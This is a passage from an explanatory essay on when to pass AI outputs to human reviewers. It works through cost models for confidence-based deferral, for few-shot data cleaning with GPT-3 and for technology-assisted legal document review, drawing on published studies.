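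Reasoning models' confidence also followed their actual accuracy more closely. But Lacombe and colleagues, whose work *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* also cites, found that longer reasoning made models more overconfident. The first result compares different kinds of model, while the second concerns giving models a larger reasoning budget, so a reasoning model could have the more useful scores and still become overconfident when it reasons for longer.

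The usual remedy is to recalibrate the scores. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure for multiple-choice questions in which the model gives each answer a score out of 100. A function fitted to other questions with known answers converts this score into an estimate of how often such answers are right. The designer then picks a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit, with a statistical guarantee that accounts for sample size.

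Chow's threshold applies to the error probability of each accepted item, so it is stricter than the same limit on the average error rate. Suppose the invoices' error probabilities are spread evenly from zero to 33.3%, and the clerk can only accept or retype each invoice. Chow's rule accepts the half below 16.7%, and the average cost is 7.5 minutes per invoice. A firm that instead allows an average error rate of 16.7% accepts every invoice. Its average cost is ten minutes, the same as retyping them all, so it gains nothing from the model.

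*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system in which a small language model passes doubtful questions to a larger one, which can pass them to a person. The system minimizes the probability of an error plus prices for computing and for each question a person answers. If an error counts as one, the price for the person is S/E. Fanconi and van der Schaar recalibrated with only 100 labelled examples, which is enough to reveal a gap of 20 percentage points but not to locate a threshold of 4%, where one would expect only four errors. The thresholds adjust as correct answers come in, but these come only from questions that the system passed on, so if the models are confidently wrong, the correct answer never enters the data.

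Recalibration also offers little protection against unfamiliar items. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish rejecting an item because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is novel. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines novelty as falling in a region with little or no training data. A smudged digit that could be a one or a seven is ambiguous, and a good confidence score for it will be low. An invoice whose layout was absent from the training data is novel, and its score may be high for no good reason. A separate test of how closely each invoice resembles the training data would help.

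A model's accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its value to a firm. Sayin, Yang and colleagues, in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, found that poorly calibrated complex models can be worth less than simple, decades-old ones that are easier to calibrate. They also argue that ranking models by accuracy implicitly sets the relative cost of errors to zero. In customer support, one of their examples, passing a request to a human agent is a nuisance, but starting the wrong automated process is worse.

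### Reasoning length as a warning sign

Besides a model's stated confidence, the length of its output can signal that an answer is uncertain. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses this signal for reasoning models, measuring length in tokens (words or parts of words). Models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them, so a long answer is more likely to be wrong. This doesn't mean that long reasoning causes errors, since making a model reason for longer usually improves its answers.

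Zellinger and Thomson tested three models on 500 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, and passed the problems with the longest outputs to a human expert. Alibaba's Qwen3 had an error rate of 2.8%. Passing on 7.5% of the problems reduced the error rate on the rest to about 1%. DeepSeek's R1 started at 5.8%, fell by about two percentage points when the expert took 7.5% of the problems, and reached 3% when the expert took 20%. OpenAI's o3 did not improve. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI had optimized the length of its reasoning in some undisclosed way. Since output length failed as a signal for one of the three models, anyone who wants to use it should first test it on their own model.

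These figures imply how costly an error must be, relative to solving a problem by hand, before passing problems to an expert is worthwhile. For Qwen3, the expert takes about 38 problems and the number of errors falls by about nine, so the model got roughly a quarter of those problems wrong. By Chow's rule, the handover is worthwhile if an error costs more than about four times as much as solving a problem by hand. This estimate is rough because it depends on a handful of errors. For R1, handing over the first 7.5% of problems is worthwhile if the ratio is above about 3.3, but handing over the next 12.5% is worthwhile only if it is above 11. At the invoices' ratio of six, a firm would give the first group to the expert and leave the second to the model.

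The benefit also depends on the expert, whom Zellinger and Thomson assume to answer instantly and perfectly. Real experts probably do worse on these problems than on average ones, since what is hard for a model is often hard for people. An expert who got 10% of the 38 problems wrong would reduce the benefit by two-fifths, and one who got a quarter wrong would eliminate it. Zellinger and Thomson call this possible effect accuracy drag, and recommend choosing experts by how well they do on difficult problems. Some able mathematicians might do badly on routine problems out of boredom.

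In the second half of the experiment, the researchers tried to save time by running a faster model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, before the reasoning model. Llama took 12 seconds per problem, compared with 90 for R1 and 126 for Qwen3, but got 30.6% of the problems wrong. The system prompted Llama to estimate how likely its answer was to be correct, then used that estimate to decide whether to accept the answer, pass the problem to the reasoning model, or send it straight to the expert. The "failing fast" in the paper's title refers to this last option.

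When Llama handled 60% of the problems instead of R1, the average response time fell by 36.5% and the computing cost by 45.8%. With Qwen3, which is much cheaper to run than R1, the savings were 37.8% and 11.6%. The time savings were smaller than Llama's speed would suggest because the problems that still reached the reasoning model were harder and took longer. The share of the models' answers that were correct also fell, from 96% to 91% with R1 and from 99% to 93% with Qwen3, averaged over handover rates from zero to 20%.

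For R1, the arrangement saves about 3.6 cents of computing per problem but adds nearly five errors per hundred problems, so it saves money only if an error costs less than about 80 cents. If someone paid $30 an hour is waiting for each answer, the 33 seconds saved are worth another 27 cents, which raises the limit to between $6 and $7. At the same wage, a missed error in an invoice costs $30, well above that limit.

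### Putting a price on errors

Zellinger (2026), in *White Elephants and Cash Cows*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, turns such comparisons into a general method. It measures each system by its expected cost per question:

computing cost + (price of latency × waiting time) + (price of error × error probability) + (price of abstention × probability of no answer).

The price of error is the most an organization would pay to avoid one error, so it corresponds to E. If a person takes over whenever the system gives no answer, the price of abstention corresponds to S.

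The thesis works out a price of error for medical diagnosis from malpractice lawsuits, which pay out about $500,000 on average. Zellinger assumes that two-thirds of lawsuits follow a real error, that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that one in 100 is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a lawsuit is (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ 1/100, or one in 1,500. Multiplying this by the average payout gives a price of error of $333. The thesis also gives a figure of about $1,000, which doesn't follow from these inputs.

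Even the $333 figure is uncertain, because it assumes that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. If one in 20 were wrong, the same lawsuits would be spread over five times as many errors and the price per error would fall to $67. More importantly, the calculation covers only legal payouts and leaves out harm to patients who never sue. If a doctor's diagnosis costs $50, a price of $333 per error means passing a case to the doctor when the probability of error is above 15%. If the full harm averaged $10,000 per error, that threshold would fall to 0.5%.

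Some decisions do not require a precise price for an error. On the hardest MATH problems, reasoning models were worth their higher computing cost once an error cost more than 14 cents, assuming that waiting cost nothing. Zellinger concludes that firms automating substantial human work should usually pay for the most capable model available.

The thesis also compares using Qwen3 alone with putting a cheaper model in front of it. With GPT-4.1 or Llama 3.3 70B in front, Qwen3 alone was generally better once an error cost more than ten cents and delays cost little. Llama 3.1 405B was the best first stage, although it was less accurate than either, and combining it with Qwen3 usually beat Qwen3 alone at error prices of up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B's estimates of its own correctness were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The threshold in this comparison also varied with the price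 of an error, whereas in the earlier experiment Llama had to handle a fixed share of the problems. The results at the highest prices are fragile because, with 250 test problems, one extra error at $10,000 adds $40 to the average cost per problem.

### Setting a target instead of a price

A firm that can't put a price on errors can set a target for reliability and find the cheapest way to meet it. Scale Labs' *The Cost of Reliable AI* ranks AI agents this way. Each agent rates its own confidence in a case and passes the case to a person if the rating is too low. The cost per case is

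model cost + (share of cases reviewed × human cost per review).

On CliniCARE-Bench, a clinical benchmark, the ranking uses a target of 85% and a human cost of about $25 per review.

| Model | Model cost | Share reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.92 | 35.2% | $9.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.51 | 33.2% | $9.81 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $2.05 | 36.4% | $11.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.10 | 91.9% | $23.07 |
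| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.95 | 100% | $25.95 |

*Selected results per case.*

Most of the cost is human time, so the cheapest model to run, gpt-oss-120b, comes sixteenth out of 19. Gemini 3.1 Pro needs a person for every case, which makes it more expensive than having no model. Near the top, GPT-5.5 would overtake Claude Sonnet 5 if a review cost more than about $29, because it passes slightly fewer cases to a person. Reviews could easily cost that much, since the cases an agent passes on are probably harder than average and take longer to review.

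The formula includes no charge for the errors that remain. Models held to the same target all get about 15% of cases wrong, so this omission matters little for ranking them unless some make more harmful errors than others. But it means that the measure can't show whether 85% is the right target. Scale Labs caps reliability at 90%, its ceiling for people. Having people handle every case would cost $25 per case, $15.28 more than using Claude Sonnet 5, and would avoid five errors per hundred cases if they got 90% right. The extra spending would pay for itself if an error cost more than about $306. By the thesis's estimate of $333 for a wrong diagnosis, a clinic should narrowly prefer people to the top-ranked model, and the case for people would be much stronger if it also counted harm to patients.

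### Rejecting items before the model runs

All of these systems run at least one language model before they decide whether a person should take over. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) asked whether a much smaller program, which they call an assessor, could predict failures from the question alone. They trained one on records of how well GPT-3 and a family of Google models had done at data wrangling, which here means converting dates, names, phone numbers and similar entries into a standard format.

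The assessor was a random forest that averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees. It used facts about the language model, such as its size, and 54 yes-or-no features of each text in the prompt, such as whether it contained a digit or an @ sign. The researchers trained it on about 194,000 results and tested it on 38,000 others. They kept all versions of a question in the same set, training or test, so that the assessor could not score well by having learned how another model did on that question.

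AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the assessor's predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the GPT-3 results, the assessor reached 0.916, compared with 0.929 for GPT-3's own confidence in its answers. For the largest version of GPT-3, the gap was wider, at 0.917 against 0.944.

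AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether they are calibrated. The researchers therefore also reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The assessor scored 0.135 and GPT-3 scored 0.110. Most of that difference came from calibration, which suggests recalibrating the assessor could remove much of it.

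For example, Zhou and colleagues rejected every item that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This removed 5,340 items, or 21.7% of the GPT-3 test set, and saved about the same share of the computing. GPT-3 had got 5,114 of these items wrong and 226 (4.2%) right, so the assessor was too pessimistic. About 31% of the remaining answers were wrong, so someone would still have had to check them.

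The linear model suggests that a 1% threshold is usually too cautious. If a clerk inspects each output perfectly and redoes the bad ones, running the AI model is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds (V + M)/S, where M is the cost of running it. If M is worth one minute, the threshold for the invoices is 30%. A threshold of 1% would be right only if running the AI model and inspecting its output together cost one-hundredth as much as doing the work by hand. That may be true of a few date formats in a spreadsheet, but not of many larger tasks.

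Later work has combined rejection in advance with choosing between models. Zellinger's thesis includes routers that send each question to a person or to one of several larger models before any of those models has run. The routers are typically language models with fewer than a billion parameters. *CALIBER* (2026) is about calibrating a language model's confidence before and after it reasons. An estimate made before the reasoning starts could save the firm most of the cost of a long answer. In work like the invoice example, though, rejecting a hopeless item early saves more by avoiding inspection than by avoiding computing. R1 cost about eight cents per problem, while two minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour cost a dollar.

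## Cleaning data: how many examples to solve first

A rule for passing doubtful items to a person treats the model's error rate as fixed. In some work, the user can lower that rate beforehand by solving a few items by hand and showing them to the model as examples. Solving each item takes time, so the user has to decide how many to solve. This choice comes up in data wrangling, the reformatting work on which researchers tested the assessor.

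A spreadsheet might contain the dates "Jul 2nd, 2019", "11/03/2020" and "2020 Mar 14", and someone has to write them all the same way before sorting the rows. According to Zhou and colleagues, this kind of work can take up to 80% of a data scientist's time. *Can language models automate data wrangling?* (Jaimovitch-López, Ferri and colleagues, 2022) gives many other examples, such as shortening "Prof. Kathleen S. Fisher" to "Fisher, K.", changing 3:40 PM to 15:40, and converting decigrams to milligrams. Each task is easy for a person, but there are so many variations that building a separate tool for each would be impractical.

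Few-shot prompting lets one language model do all of these cleaning tasks. The user writes a prompt with a few solved examples, followed by an unsolved item for the model to complete. A prompt might pair 290386 with 29-03-86 and then give 250374, for which the right answer is 25-03-74. The examples don't retrain the model, so the user has to include them again with every new item.

A single example often fits more than one rule. In one prompt that Jaimovitch-López and colleagues used, the example turns "08:50-09:30" into "09:30", and the new item is "09:50-08:30". The rule could be to take the second time, which gives "08:30", or the later time, which gives "09:50". A second example with the later time first would show which rule is intended. The researchers picked their examples at random, so a user who picks examples that exclude wrong rules may need fewer.

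### The Supply-Inspect Cost Framework

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues designed their framework for this choice. It counts the solved examples a user must supply, the outputs the user must inspect (some right, some needing correction), and the wrong outputs that pass undetected. The user can work before the model runs, by solving examples, or afterwards, by checking its answers, and can save work at either stage by tolerating more errors.

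The framework includes graphical representations and metrics that cover all of these costs, and algorithms for reducing them in static and dynamic settings. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use data wrangling to illustrate the algorithms, which they say go beyond rejection rules. A rejection rule only decides which outputs to use, whereas here the user also chooses how much to spend on improving the outputs.

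The linear model from the first section can express a simple version of the trade-off. Suppose a table has N items and the user solves k of them as examples. Let pₖ be the model's error rate with k examples. If the user inspects all the other outputs and catches every error, the total cost is

kS + (N − k)(V + pₖR).

One more example lowers this total if

(N − k − 1)(pₖ − pₖ₊₁)R > S − V − pₖR.

The left side is the saving in repairs on the remaining items. The right side is the net cost of the example, which is less than S because the user would otherwise have had to inspect that item and possibly repair it. Longer tables justify more examples because the saving grows with table length and the net cost does not.

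### How much examples helped GPT-3

Jaimovitch-López and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 117 tasks involving dates, emails, free text, names, phone numbers, times and units. Each task had 32 items, and an answer counted as right only if it matched the expected text exactly. Zhou and colleagues report that Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, got 56% right with one example, 68% with four and almost 90% with ten. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these figures are out of date, but they are a rare measurement of how much extra examples improved accuracy.

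Accuracy rose most sharply between zero examples and one, and levelled off at around nine. Zhou and colleagues report that Davinci's accuracy averaged 68.9% over all the settings from zero to ten examples, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A spread that wide implies that accuracy without any examples was close to zero. The prompts for these tasks contained no instructions, so without an example the model received only an input such as 250374 and could not infer what the user wanted.

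Larger models needed fewer examples. In a 2021 workshop version of the study, Jaimovitch-López and colleagues found that Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, got about 50% right with four examples, and Davinci did about as well with one. The largest Google model in Zhou and colleagues' data reached 77.6% with three examples, well above Davinci's accuracy with four.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks, and GPT-3 did best on emails and worst on units. The workshop version breaks down the results for units, averaged over the four sizes of GPT-3 and over one to four examples. The models got between 55% and 74% right when they only had to copy the number or the unit out of "56.77cl". They got about 20% right when they had to name the quantity it measured (volume), and between 0% and 9% when they had to convert one unit to another. At the invoices' ratios, solving by hand becomes cheaper at an error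 rate of 80%. The error rate for conversions is well above that, so the user should do them by hand or with a formula.

### Choosing the number

The researchers measured accuracy and called for studies of working data scientists, but they did not time anyone, so the costs in the following illustration are invented. Solving or repairing an item costs 1, and inspecting one costs 0.2, the same ratios as for the invoices. The user inspects every output and catches every error. The accuracies are Davinci's, with "almost 90%" taken as 90%.

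| Examples solved first | Accuracy | Cost for 15 items | Cost for 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 10.0 | 64.4 |
| 4 | 68% | 9.7 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 90% | 11.5 | 37.0 |
| All by hand | – | 15.0 | 100.0 |

For 100 items, ten examples are clearly best. For 15 items, four are best, because solving ten leaves only five for the model. Of these three options, one example is best for tables of up to 13 items, four for 14 to 23, and ten for longer tables.

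The workshop version also tested two and three examples, and Davinci got 63% right with either number. With two examples, 15 items would cost 9.4, slightly less than with four, and four would be the best choice only for tables of 22 or 23 items. This calculation combines figures from two versions of the test that didn't fully agree (with one example, Davinci got about 50% right in the workshop version, not 56%). But it suggests that on a short list, the second example is worth more than later ones. That makes sense if the second example mainly rules out a wrong reading of the first.

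The number of examples matters little when the table is short. At 15 items, all of these options have a cost between 9.4 and 11.5. At 100 items, choosing one example instead of ten wastes as much time as solving 27 items by hand. A user with a long table is therefore better off solving too many examples than too few.

A higher inspection cost also favours solving more examples first, because nobody has to check the items solved by hand. If inspecting an item took half as long as solving it, 15 items would cost about 13.0 in total with either four or ten examples.

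The costs in the table are for examples taken from the items the user has to clean. If the user makes up the examples instead, all N items are still left to clean, and the cost is kS + N(V + pₖR). For 15 items, that comes to 10.6 with one example, 11.8 with four and 14.5 with ten, so one is best. If the user already has ten clean rows from an earlier job, it is best to use all of them as examples, which lowers the cost for 15 items to 4.5.

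When a table has missing values, its complete rows can serve as examples for filling them in, so nobody has to solve any examples first. On data about satellites, British addresses and tennis players, GPT-3's average score rose from 0.48 with no complete rows in the prompt to 0.80 with nine. The score is the share of correct answers for text and categories, and a measure of closeness for numbers, so subtracting it from one doesn't give the error rate.

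Free examples still add to the cost of running the model, because the user pays to process them again with every item. Davinci cost six cents per 750 words when Zhou and colleagues were writing. At that price, 100 words of examples added 0.8 cents per item, about as much as one second of work by a clerk paid $30 an hour. If the clerk takes ten seconds to retype a date, the examples cost about a tenth as much as solving the item by hand.

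Using a better tool can save more than using better examples. On 26 tasks with one example each, GPT-3 and two commercial tools, Trifacta Wrangler and FlashFill (the Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column from a pattern), averaged between 42% and 56%. DBK, a research system that identifies the kind of data and then picks suitable functions, averaged 99%. The DBK result comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers, on tasks that may have suited it. Taken at face value, it would reduce the cost for 100 items to about 22, compared with 37 for Davinci with ten examples. Learning DBK for a single table would then be worthwhile if it took less time than cleaning 15 items by hand.

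Jaimovitch-López and colleagues object to comparisons of this kind because a user would need dozens of specialized tools and have to learn which one suits each problem. In the terms of the GPT-3 questionnaires, every tool has its own one-off cost, D. A language model spreads much of that cost over all the tasks it can do, which favours it for somebody who cleans many small, varied tables, although the specialized tool has the advantage for one enormous table of dates.

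### Accepting the outputs unchecked

The costs so far leave out E because the user catches every error. If the user accepts every output without looking, the cost becomes

kS + (N − k)pₖE.

The next table gives this cost for different values of E, measured in multiples of the time it takes to solve an item.

| Loss per error (E) | 15 items: 1 example | 4 examples | 10 examples | 100 items: 1 example | 4 examples | 10 examples |
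|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 10.3 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 44.6 | 34.7 | 19.0 |
| 1.5 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 23.5 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 131.7 | 96.2 | 37.0 |
| 6 | 38.0 | 25.1 | 13.0 | 262.4 | 188.3 | 64.0 |

For 15 items, the best number of examples now depends on how much an error costs. One example is best if an error costs less than about 1.1 times as much as solving an item, four are best if it costs up to about twice as much, and ten are best above that. For 100 items, ten examples are best in every row, and inspection is then worthwhile only if E is above 3.

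At the invoices' ratio of six, a user who doesn't inspect the 15 items should solve ten of them first, at a total cost of 13, while a user who does inspect should solve four, at a total cost of 9.7. Examples and inspection are partly substitutes, so someone who sets the number of examples without deciding how much to check afterwards can easily get both wrong.

Unreliable inspection falls between these two cases. If the user catches only half of the errors and E is 6, each wrong output costs an average of 3.5 instead of 1. For 15 items, the total is 25.4 with one example, 18.5 with four and 12.8 with ten. The first two totals are higher than the cost of doing everything by hand. A user who overestimates their own checking will supply too few examples and blame the model for errors that a few more minutes spent on examples would have prevented.

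GPT-3 could not have taken over the inspection. When the researchers asked it to pick out anomalies in columns of numbers, its median success rate was 16%. They also planted values from other columns among categories such as car models, and its average success rate there was 35%. The 16% figure is less reliable because the correct answers came from a statistical rule for outliers, and an outlier isn't always an error.

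### Turning corrected outputs into examples

In the procedure so far, the user solves all the examples at the start and then runs the model on everything else. It is usually cheaper to solve one example first, run the model on the next item, correct the answer if necessary, and add it to the prompt. Each new example then costs an inspection and perhaps a repair instead of a full solution.

Suppose Davinci's accuracy rises in a straight line between the measured points, from 56% to 68% and then to 90%. The first example costs 1, and the next nine cost 4.4 in total, instead of the 9 it would cost to solve them by hand. Each later item costs 0.3. The total is 6.9 for 15 items and 32.4 for 100, compared with 9.7 and 37 for the best choices in the earlier table. There is also no longer any need to choose the number of examples in advance.

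Working one item at a time also lets users find out early that the model can't do a task. Someone who asks GPT-3 to convert units will see three or four wrong answers in a row and can stop there, whereas a user who solves ten examples first finds out only after solving all ten.

The method depends on good inspection, because any wrong answer the person misses becomes an example for all the items that follow. The person also has to wait for the model between items, which would be tedious with a slow model. More examples do not always help. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 sometimes followed the right pattern with a few examples and then departed from it when they added more, so it would be sensible to stop adding examples once the answers are consistently right.

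### Models that need few examples or none

An instruction can provide much of the benefit of examples. The researchers gave GPT-3 ten values from a column and asked what kind of data they were. It answered correctly 20% of the time when asked for the values' "domain" and 70% of the time when asked for their "semantic type". Some of the answers marked wrong were reasonable, such as "place" for a column of cities, so part of the improvement came from matching the expected word more closely. Even so, the new wording took a few seconds to write and applied to every column.

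Current models can follow a plain instruction, such as "write all dates as day, month and year". The number of examples can therefore start at zero, and the cost of writing the instruction, D, replaces kS. Suppose a model given only an instruction makes mistakes in 2% of rows. Leaving D aside, 100 rows cost 22 with full inspection. Accepting them all without inspection costs 2E, which is 12 at the invoices' ratio of six, so inspection isn't worthwhile.

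Solving examples can still save more time than it takes, but only on longer tables. If one example cut the error rate from 2% to 1%, a user who inspects everything would need at least 80 rows to recover the time spent solving it. A user who accepts everything at a ratio of six would need only 16, because each avoided error saves more. But with GPT-3, solving a second example was worthwhile even for a 15-row table.

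Examples can also resolve ambiguity in instructions. *How Wrangling Tools Shape Wrangling*, a study of how people use data-cleaning software, finds that requests in ordinary language make complex changes easy to specify but introduce ambiguity and make the results harder to predict. More explicit methods give the user greater control but take more effort and lead to mistakes of their own. A request to "standardize the dates" leaves open whether 03/04/2021 is in March or April. If the table contains no clue, a stronger model can't work out which is right, but one solved example shows it.

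When the model is this good, a user may get more from solved rows by keeping them out of the prompt and using them to estimate the error rate. At the invoices' ratios, it is safe to accept everything if the error rate is below 4%. Ten correct answers in a row are weak evidence that the rate is that low, because a model that is wrong a quarter of the time would produce such a run about once in 18 attempts. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 4%, the user has to check 74 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, which costs about 15 at 0.2 per check. On a table of 100 rows, that leaves few rows to skip, but on a table of 10,000, it could replace a full inspection costing more than 2,000.

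### Checking a program once

A user with 10,000 rows can also ask the model to write a program that cleans them. Li and colleagues (2024) describe a system in which a language model writes the code and the system tests it on sample data with known answers. If the code passes, the system runs it on the rows the code can handle and sends the rest elsewhere. If no program works for a task, the system uses another method.

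MotherDuck, a database company, summarized this work under its original title, *Towards Efficient Data Wrangling with LLMs using Code Generation*. For data transformations, the summary reports an improvement of 37 points at best in F1, a score that combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The method also used a fraction of the computing. Sending a million rows to a model one by one takes hours and costs hundreds of dollars, and the model may give a different result for the same row on another run.

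This last difference matters for inspection. An ordinary data-cleaning program always gives the same output for the same input, so a check is still valid when the program runs again. When a language model processes each row separately, a check covers only the output the person looked at.

Most of the work a user does to clean data with a program stays the same however many rows there are. Suppose the user solves five rows as tests and then spends as long reading and trying out the program as it would take to clean ten rows by hand. The program leaves 2% of the other rows for the user to solve and gets the rest right.

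| Method | Cost for 100 rows | Cost for 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Model on each row, inspect everything | 22 | 2,200 |
| Model on each row, accept everything (E = 6) | 12 | 1,200 |
| Program, checked once | 17 | 215 |

Because the program has to be written and checked first, it becomes cheaper than inspecting every row only at about 75 rows, and cheaper than accepting the model's answer for every row at about 150. These figures depend on the program getting almost everything right. For 10,000 rows, it would lose its advantage over accepting the model's answers if about 1.7% of the rows it processed contained unnoticed errors.

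A program's mistakes also tend to come in groups. If it reads 03/04/2021 as 4 March when a supplier meant 3 April, it will get every ambiguous date from that supplier wrong. Looking at the first few rows is a poor way to find such a mistake. If it affects 1% of the rows, ten randomly chosen rows have about a 10% chance of including an affected row. Yet *How Wrangling Tools Shape Wrangling* (2026) reports that people working in Jupyter, a programming notebook, relied heavily on previews of their data. Grouping the rows by format and checking at least one from each group would be better.

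Solved examples can rule out some wrong programs, but they may not rule out all of them. Li and Ellis, in *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?*, study systems that generate a program from pairs of inputs and outputs. Such a system can discard any program that fails on the user's examples without taking up the user's time. But a program that picks the second of two times and one that picks the later time will both turn "08:50-09:30" into "09:30", so this example can't distinguish them. The user has to supply another example that does, or notice the difference when checking the results.

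The system that Li and colleagues describe can also test code against answers from a language model, so the user doesn't have to solve any rows. But the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the answers. If both treat every date as American, the code will pass the test but get all the British dates wrong.

On the other hand, grouped mistakes are easy to repair if somebody finds them in time. The user corrects one line and reruns the program, which is the same work for ten wrong rows as for a thousand. The linear model doesn't fit this case because it assumes that repair cost grows with the number of errors. Rerunning the program is enough only if the user has kept the original data and nobody has yet acted on the wrong dates. If a firm has already paid a thousand invoices on the wrong day, correcting the program won't undo the late fees.

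## Legal document review: different prices for different documents

In the spreadsheet case, solving a row took the same time whether the user needed it as an example or just wanted it done. In legal document review, a senior lawyer may label the documents that train a model while a much cheaper team reads the rest, so the cost of a document depends on who reads it and when.

In a civil lawsuit, each side can ask the other for its documents on a subject, and the other must then find them among what may be hundreds of thousands of emails and files. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some of the documents as relevant or irrelevant. A classifier learns from these labels and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant. The lawyers keep reviewing until they have found a target share of the relevant documents, called the recall target. If a collection contains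 1,000 relevant documents and the target is 80%, they have to find 800.

In a one-phase review, every document the lawyers read also trains the classifier, which updates its ranking until the review ends, whereas in a two-phase review, training stops and a second team reads the top of the final ranking. Some lawyers and researchers promote one-phase review as the modern method, but the US Justice Department's model agreement for antitrust cases assumes two phases. In *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) argue that either can be cheaper, depending on what each kind of document costs to review.

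### Four unit costs

A label on a training document affects the ranking of many others, so firms sometimes want senior lawyers to label these documents, at up to $1,000 an hour. Contract lawyers who only review may cost $40 an hour. The cost also depends on whether a document is relevant. A reviewer can often dismiss an irrelevant email from its subject line, but may have to read a relevant one in full and then decide whether it is privileged (confidential legal advice that the client can lawfully withhold). Yang and colleagues therefore use four unit costs.

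| | Relevant document | Irrelevant document |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one | αₚ | αₙ |
| Phase two | βₚ | βₙ |

Suppose the lawyers train the classifier on t batches of b documents each and find Qₜ relevant ones. If they need Q to reach the target, the second team has to find the other Q − Qₜ. Let ρₜ be the number of documents this team must read from the top of the ranking to do so. The total cost of stopping the training after t batches is

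αₚQₜ + αₙ(bt − Qₜ) + βₚ(Q − Qₜ) + βₙ[ρₜ − (Q − Qₜ)].

If phase one reaches the target, the last two terms disappear. A one-phase review is therefore a two-phase review in which training continues until the second team has nothing left to review. Another batch of training reduces ρₜ by leaving fewer relevant documents to find and by improving the ranking.

For example, under plan A, reviewers read 300 documents in phase one and reach the target. Under plan B, they read only 100 in phase one, so the classifier is worse and the second team has to read another 400.

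| Cost per document in phase one (phase two = 1) | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 500 |
| 2 | 600 | 600 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 900 |
| 25 | 7,500 | 2,900 |

The two plans cost the same when a document costs half as much in phase two, because plan A's 200 extra training documents save the second team from reading 400. The last row uses the ratio between $1,000 and $40 an hour. If phase one costs α per document and phase two costs β, another batch of b documents saves money only if it spares the second team more than bα/β documents. If α is ten times β, a batch of 200 has to spare them more than 2,000. Later batches usually improve the classifier less than earlier ones, so training should stop early when it is expensive.

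The extra cost of relevant documents affects this choice only if it differs between phases. If each relevant document needs a privilege check that costs the same in either phase, the checks add the same amount to both plans, because both find the same number of relevant documents. But if relevant documents take three times as long to read, the extra time costs more in phase one. Suppose both plans find 80 relevant documents, and plan B finds 30 of them in phase one. At a ratio of five, plan A now costs 2,300 and plan B 1,300, so B's advantage grows from 600 to 1,000. The plans tie at a ratio of about 1.7 instead of 2.

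### Which workflow costs less

Yang and colleagues tested these predictions by simulating reviews of two collections that people had already labelled. One contains 804,414 news articles, and the other contains 274,124 emails to and from Jeb Bush when he was governor of Florida. They also used a random fifth of the news articles to see whether collection size mattered. The "relevant" documents were those in a chosen category, such as news about Algeria. Each simulated review started from one relevant document, used training batches of 200 documents, and had a recall target of 80%.

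The next table compares two-phase with one-phase review when both use relevance feedback, which means training on the highest-ranked documents. The four numbers in each cost setting are αₚ, αₙ, βₚ and βₙ.

| Cost setting | All news | Emails | A fifth of the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| Training costs double (2, 2, 1, 1) | 11% | 16% | 16% |
| Training costs ten times as much (10, 10, 1, 1) | 36% | 38% | 47% |
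| As above, and relevant documents cost double (20, 10, 2, 1) | 39% | 41% | 48% |
| Training and relevant documents each cost five times as much (25, 5, 5, 1) | 30% | 36% | 37% |
| Senior lawyers settle privilege as they read (20, 20, 11, 1) | 33% | 32% | 47% |

*Average saving from using two phases instead of one.*

When all documents cost the same to review, two-phase review saves a little, but only because it can stop partway through a batch. Otherwise, one-phase review is best. When training documents cost ten times as much as the others, two phases save more than a third. In one simulated review, the cheapest point to stop training was batch 20 when costs were equal and batch 9 when training documents cost ten times as much. Stopping at batch 9 cut the total cost by 41%.

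The cost of a review also depends on which documents are used to train the classifier. With uncertainty sampling, lawyers label the documents that the classifier is least sure about, which can improve the ranking but finds fewer relevant documents during training. On the full news collection, a two-phase review with uncertainty sampling cost about 10% more than one-phase relevance feedback when unit costs were equal, but 47% less in the (20, 10, 2, 1) setting. Uncertainty sampling did best on common categories, where the cost of training a good classifier is spread over many documents. For news about Burma, which was rare and easy to recognize, training on a single batch of top-ranked documents and handing over the rest was cheaper.

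These savings are probably larger than a law firm would achieve, because the researchers picked the best stopping point for each review in hindsight. They also found that as training gets more expensive, fewer stopping points come within 10% of the lowest cost, so guessing the stopping point wrongly is more likely to be costly. The cost settings are illustrative, because little data had been published on how long lawyers take to review different documents. But the direction of the result follows from the cost formula, and it was the same in all three collections once training cost ten times as much.

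### The price behind a recall target

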